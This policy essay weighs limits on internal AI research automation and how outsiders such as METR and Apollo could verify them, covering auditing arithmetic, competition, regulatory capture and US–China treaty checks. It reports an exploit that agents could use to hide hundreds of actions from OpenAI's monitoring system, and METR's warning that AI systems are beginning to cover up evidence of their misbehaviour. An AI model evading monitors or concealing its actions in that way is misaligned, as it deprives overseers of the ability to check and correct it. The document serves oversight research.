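| Fixed shares | The amount of capabilities research | Lower capability levels, unless regulators tighten the shares |
| Internal model transparency | The private reward for automating AI research | Higher levels, if companies respond by investing less |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Work that assessors consider too dangerous | Higher levels, if assessors recognise the danger |

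AI Futures Project would generally introduce its options in order of difficulty, beginning with a pause, then fixed shares or the nine-month wait, and finally the risk ceiling. Fixed shares slow progress immediately, even if nobody can yet say how dangerous a model is, but they also slow work that might have been safe.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would avoid that cost by having the government act only when AI research automation crosses a threshold for severe risk. The government would then encourage companies to shift chips and staff to serving customers, developing new applications and researching safety. IFP argues that AI could still improve much faster under this policy than it does now. The approach suits people who doubt that automation will cause a dangerous acceleration, but it depends on recognising the threshold in time.

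A legislator could combine a fixed maximum for research computing with a risk ceiling. The maximum would still slow internal work if assessors gave in to pressure. The ceiling could stop a company that found a dangerous method needing few chips. Each month, the company would have to obey whichever limit was stricter.

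## Whether outsiders could check internal limits, and whether they would survive competition

When a company releases a model, the release date is public and anyone with an account can test the model. Only people the company lets in can see its training runs or watch models work on its research. To check a limit on internal work, an outsider would have to learn when the company trained Model A and on how many chips, whether engineers used it to write Model B's code, or how the company divided its chips between research and customers. Even a limit that outsiders could check might not last if less careful competitors overtook the companies that obeyed it.

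### What each method could verify

| Method | Limits on training | Waiting periods | Shares of computing power | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Give dates and sizes | Describe the rule | Give the shares | Whatever the company omits or gets wrong |
| Protected whistleblowers | Could expose a large secret run | Could expose widespread violations | Could expose gross misreporting | Small violations and exact shares |
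| Embedded evaluators | Yes, with training records | Yes, with logs of the model's work | Yes, with records of each job | Anything outside their access or too time-consuming to review |
| Tests of internal models | Only a cap on capability | Only a ceiling on the capability of research models | No | How the company trained or used the model |
| Computing records | Yes, for dates and sizes | Only if they identify the model and the task | Yes | The purpose of a job with a false label |
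| Hardware monitoring | Yes, for large runs | Hardly | Partly | The purpose of the work, and unmonitored chips |

Reports are the easiest method, and the California and New York laws already depend on them. But a company can claim to have kept a limit when it has not, or draw conclusions that its evidence does not support. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. For this, its reviewers used material that the public lacked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. Reports still have some value. Zvi finds that they often reveal facts that embarrass the companies, and a regulator can punish a company that makes false statements in them.

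AI Futures Project thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify shares of computing power, if the government imposed harsh penalties. This method works best when many people must know about a violation. A secret pretraining run on hundreds of thousands of chips would involve many engineers, any of whom could report it. But if one researcher asked Model A for help two days before its waiting period ended, perhaps nobody else would notice.

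Employees also need to feel safe talking to outsiders. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He argues that the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage other employees from cooperating with outsiders.

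Outsiders can test internal models if companies agree. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models. Such tests could show whether a model exceeded a capability cap, but testers would need other evidence that the company had provided its most capable model. A company can also refuse. People who spoke to the Financial Times said Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

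A waiting period is the hardest limit to check because someone has to look at what the model was doing and decide whether it was AI research. Embedded evaluators are best placed to do this. Amodei wrote in September, as quoted by The Indian Express, that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. AI Futures Project proposes that they confirm that chips said to be serving customers are doing so, and that the company is not training on banned data.

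Computing records make this work easier. Take the company with 1 million chips that must use 700,000 of them for customers, and suppose that 50,000 of those 700,000 secretly run research. An auditor who inspected 50 of the 700,000 at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one violation:

1 − (1 − 50,000/700,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.97

A small team could therefore check what share of computing power goes to research, provided it chose which chips to inspect and could tell research from customers' work. Random checks would be much less effective at enforcing a waiting period. If only 70 of the 700,000 chips were running forbidden research, 50 inspections would have a 0.5% chance of finding any of them, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 inspections. To catch such violations, the team would need software that searched all the logs, probably with the help of AI.

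The logs may be wrong even if the company is honest. In a summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system, researchers from METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI has since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers have not verified this. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and recommended that companies protect monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. An evaluator who relied on a log that agents could alter might miss research that a waiting period forbids.

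Hardware monitoring depends less on the company's own records. Network taps, which observe the traffic between computers, could help distinguish training from service to customers, because the chips in a large training run exchange enormous amounts of data. AI Futures Project warns that badly designed taps could threaten customers' privacy. It also suggests methods that need no new hardware. For example, a protected part of a chip could certify which program has run, or a company could use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about its computations without revealing the underlying data. A company could probably defeat these methods only by physically tampering with its own data centres, which AI Futures Project considers unlikely. None of them would show whether an approved program was helping to design the next model or a customer's website.

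### Embedded evaluation since the September pledges

OpenAI had tried a limited form of embedded evaluation before Amodei and Altman made their pledges on 12 September 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI for a review that ran from 21 July to 11 August. They could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but an escort accompanied them on site and their OpenAI computers never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the researchers could not disclose what it had removed.

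After the pledges, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. If an evaluator with such business found a violation of a training limit, it would have to report a client that it also earned money from elsewhere.

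METR's access to Anthropic is closer to what Amodei promised. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to METR as openly as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks.

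Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but may publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of inspectors and have decades of experience with them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Krell is right if METR is supposed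 to assess everything the company does, but six people could more plausibly check one well-defined limit, such as a training date or a share of chips.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled came from a separate project. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said the project began well before the September pledge. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Even so, deep access let METR learn when Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models and how well they scored, which is most of the information needed to enforce a cap and a minimum interval.

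OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded evaluations, which Zvi describes:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with conditions on what they learn from employees |
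| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a broader study of monitoring not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms leave OpenAI with a lot of control. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's two public reports, though it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but a company would be reluctant to confirm an employee's account of a secret violation.

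Zvi welcomes the four projects but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI adopted a waiting period, the agreements would not require anyone to check whether it complied. All three dismissed researchers consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

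OpenAI describes the agreements as a way to keep its commitments under the White House accord it signed with other companies in September. It says there are no agreed standards yet for embedded assessment. It may widen access later. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, with more models and more information about how test results affect release decisions.

Companies have reasons besides embarrassment to restrict access. They fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors, and each evaluator is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several companies' unreleased models would be a much more valuable target.

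### Whether anyone can confirm Anthropic's delay

Tech Trenches objects that no outsider could verify the six-week delay in Anthropic's pretraining. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough to proceed.

The newsletter's author concedes that Anthropic's share prospectus is some evidence of a delay, because a company that makes a false statement to investors risks legal penalties. He therefore believes that Anthropic did postpone something, but the prospectus doesn't show why or for exactly how long. A training run can be delayed because chips arrive late, and a company could then describe the delay as a safety measure.

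Evaluators with inside access are better placed to check. METR's staff could look for planning documents from before the decision, note when training starts, and ask engineers what they did in the meantime. METR has already dated three training runs, which suggests that evaluators with such access can establish these facts. But having access does not mean that anyone has made these checks. Anthropic could make them easier by giving evaluators its schedule before it announces any future delay.

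The dispute also shows why a legal minimum interval would be easier to enforce than a voluntary delay. An auditor needs only two dates to check that a company waited six months between training runs, but can't verify a delay without knowing what the company would otherwise have done.

Amodei wrote in November that self-regulation by big technology companies is not enough. He was arguing for legislation, but Tech Trenches applies the remark to Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

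### Why a company that binds itself alone loses ground

Suppose two companies have equally strong models and improve them by 15 ECI points a year. If one stops for six months, the other moves 7.5 points ahead. The company that stopped may lose customers, investors and staff, and the less careful company may produce a dangerous model anyway. Each company therefore has a reason not to stop first.

Under competitive pressure, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

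The change makes sense for a company that expects a less careful competitor to take the lead if it pauses. But if every company adopted the same condition, nobody would pause in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners. In June, Anthropic made another conditional pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called it a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

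Better verification could make conditional pledges more useful. The AI Futures Project suggests that once all companies trusted the same risk assessments, they could slow down in small steps, each continuing to slow only if the others did. It calls this approach very fragile, since any frontier company could defect and restart the race. But if evaluators noticed within days, a company that defected would have much less time to gain from it.

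Anthropic slowed some of its work in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Freedom Bunker reports that Google introduced four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

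Investors did not seem alarmed by the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the news broke, though funds were also buying them that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes. A short delay may do little harm to a leading company, especially if it continues research and product releases. But a company might still be unable to comply alone with a nine-month wait or a large cut in research computing.

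### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the former White House adviser who now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, responded to the companies' warnings in a post of 13 September by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down (reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He argued that the two companies already dominate the frontier and need nobody's permission. If they made their restraint depend on getting the regulations they wanted, he would see it as another attempt at regulatory capture.

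Sacks's argument is strongest against companies that describe their own models as dangerous but carry on until somebody passes a law. It is weaker as a plan for slowing down. Two companies could agree to slow down together, but Sacks also told them to stop asking for exemptions from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to the other, and Google's recent releases suggest that both would have to worry about Google too.

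Sacks prefers product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, to a system of approvals. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that from 9 December the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability rules. The EU also has the AI Act, so a government doesn't have to choose between the two approaches. Product liability also suits released models better than internal ones. If an internal model harms an outsider, as at Hugging Face, the victim may be able to sue for negligence. But outsiders can't sue over a dangerous training run they never hear about, and damages would come too late if an AI system took control.

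In August, Sacks had attacked a proposal for a body that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He predicted that approvals would take years, as they do for drugs and aircraft, and that China would win. This objection applies even more to limits on training, because a company would have no new model to use even in-house while it waited.

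Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits burden small companies more than large ones because an audit costs roughly the same for both, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. Its historical example is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. Tech Trenches raises a similar worry about Amodei's proposed law, which would require government tests, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic could manage these requirements, but a new company trying to reach the frontier would find them much harder.

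Amodei's November essay answers part of the charge. In passages Zvi quotes, he writes that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with it would not let a company escape liability. He would also let states go further than federal law in most areas. These positions are awkward for a company that only wants light federal rules to protect it from lawsuits and stricter state laws.

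Anthropic's lobbying gives critics better evidence. Tech Trenches reports that the company had promoted a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. After the draft leaked in October, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state laws.

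When Sacks made the charge in October 2025, Albergotti replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it" and that the two sides genuinely disagree about the technology. He is probably right, since Anthropic's founders worried about AI risk long before they had a dominant company to protect. But sincere people can write rules that favour their own company. Legislators should judge a limit by whom it burdens, and the government could pay for audits to reduce the cost to new frontier companies.

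The charge extends to the evaluators. Sacks claimed that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and Townhall argues that people who invested in Anthropic also fund the movement that wants to regulate it. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has twice publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which is hard to explain if it is merely protecting the company. Still, an evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to be tactful. Evaluators would have much less reason if a regulator chose them and guaranteed their access.

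### Whether slower American companies would let China win

A limit that every American company obeyed could still fail if Chinese companies overtook them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, and the first Chinese reactions support him. Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto, and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

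AI Futures Project argues that the United States could slow down for a limited time even if China did not. It estimates that American models are about 4 to 8 months ahead. It thinks China would take about a year to catch up even if American progress stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. These estimates imply that China would advance at one-third to two-thirds of its current pace without new American work to copy. Amodei similarly writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

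How China copies American models affects which limit would slow it most. A limit on release prevents Chinese companies from distilling the strongest American models, but spies can still steal them from the developer's computers. A limit on training prevents both, because there is no stronger model to distil or steal. A waiting period prevents neither, and may encourage a company to release its model sooner.

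AI Futures Project adds that American companies could not currently protect their models from a determined state. If they raced to build an AI system far more capable than people, China might steal it almost immediately. If they slowed down while improving security, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most. The government could relax the limit if China came close to overtaking them. China might also regulate its own companies, because it too wants AI to be safe.

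This argument depends heavily on the estimate that a year is available. If Chinese researchers need American discoveries less than AI Futures Project assumes, it could be closer to four months. The government would also have to notice that China was catching up, which is difficult if Chinese companies keep their best models in-house. Once American companies had moved their researchers and chips to other work, they might need months to regain their former speed. AI Futures Project acknowledges that slowing down early could use up a lead that would be more valuable later. A moderate limit combined with better security is less risky than a complete halt.

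### Checking companies and checking states

Within one country, a government can fine a company, enter its offices and protect employees who report violations. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough, with software-based proofs as an extra safeguard. A domestic limit may last only about a year if China does not join, so inspectors don't need a system built to stay secure for decades.

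An agreement between the United States and China could provide years or even decades of extra time, but each side would have to assume that the other might cheat with the full resources of a state. A government could tamper with chips inside its own data centres, alter monitoring equipment before installation, or intimidate whistleblowers. AI Futures Project therefore wants engineers to develop stronger hardware-based checks, including network taps and modifications that would let existing data centres serve models but not train them.

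Inspectors would also have to look for "dark compute", chips that a country had never declared. A government could investigate a hidden data centre as a crime under a domestic scheme, but under a treaty the government itself might be hiding it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues tries to address this by placing nearly all large collections of chips in monitored facilities. Acting early would make the task easier, since countries acquire more chips every year.

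The United States and China would each probably demand more access than a domestic regulator needs, and they would find it harder to agree on auditors. American companies already worry that evaluators could carry secrets to domestic competitors, and they would worry much more about inspectors acceptable to China. AI Futures Project suggests that both countries could publish all their AI research, which would make violations easier to spot and reduce the reward for private discoveries. It considers this less attractive if only the United States publishes, because China could use the work without offering anything in return.

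If the two countries agreed to pause tomorrow, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips because neither could verify what the other was running. Installing monitoring equipment beforehand would let them stop training while they kept serving customers.

A long agreement would also create a new danger if it broke down, because companies would by then have many chips that they weren't using to improve AI and could switch them all to research at once. As a deterrent, AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side could destroy the other's chips if the agreement collapsed.
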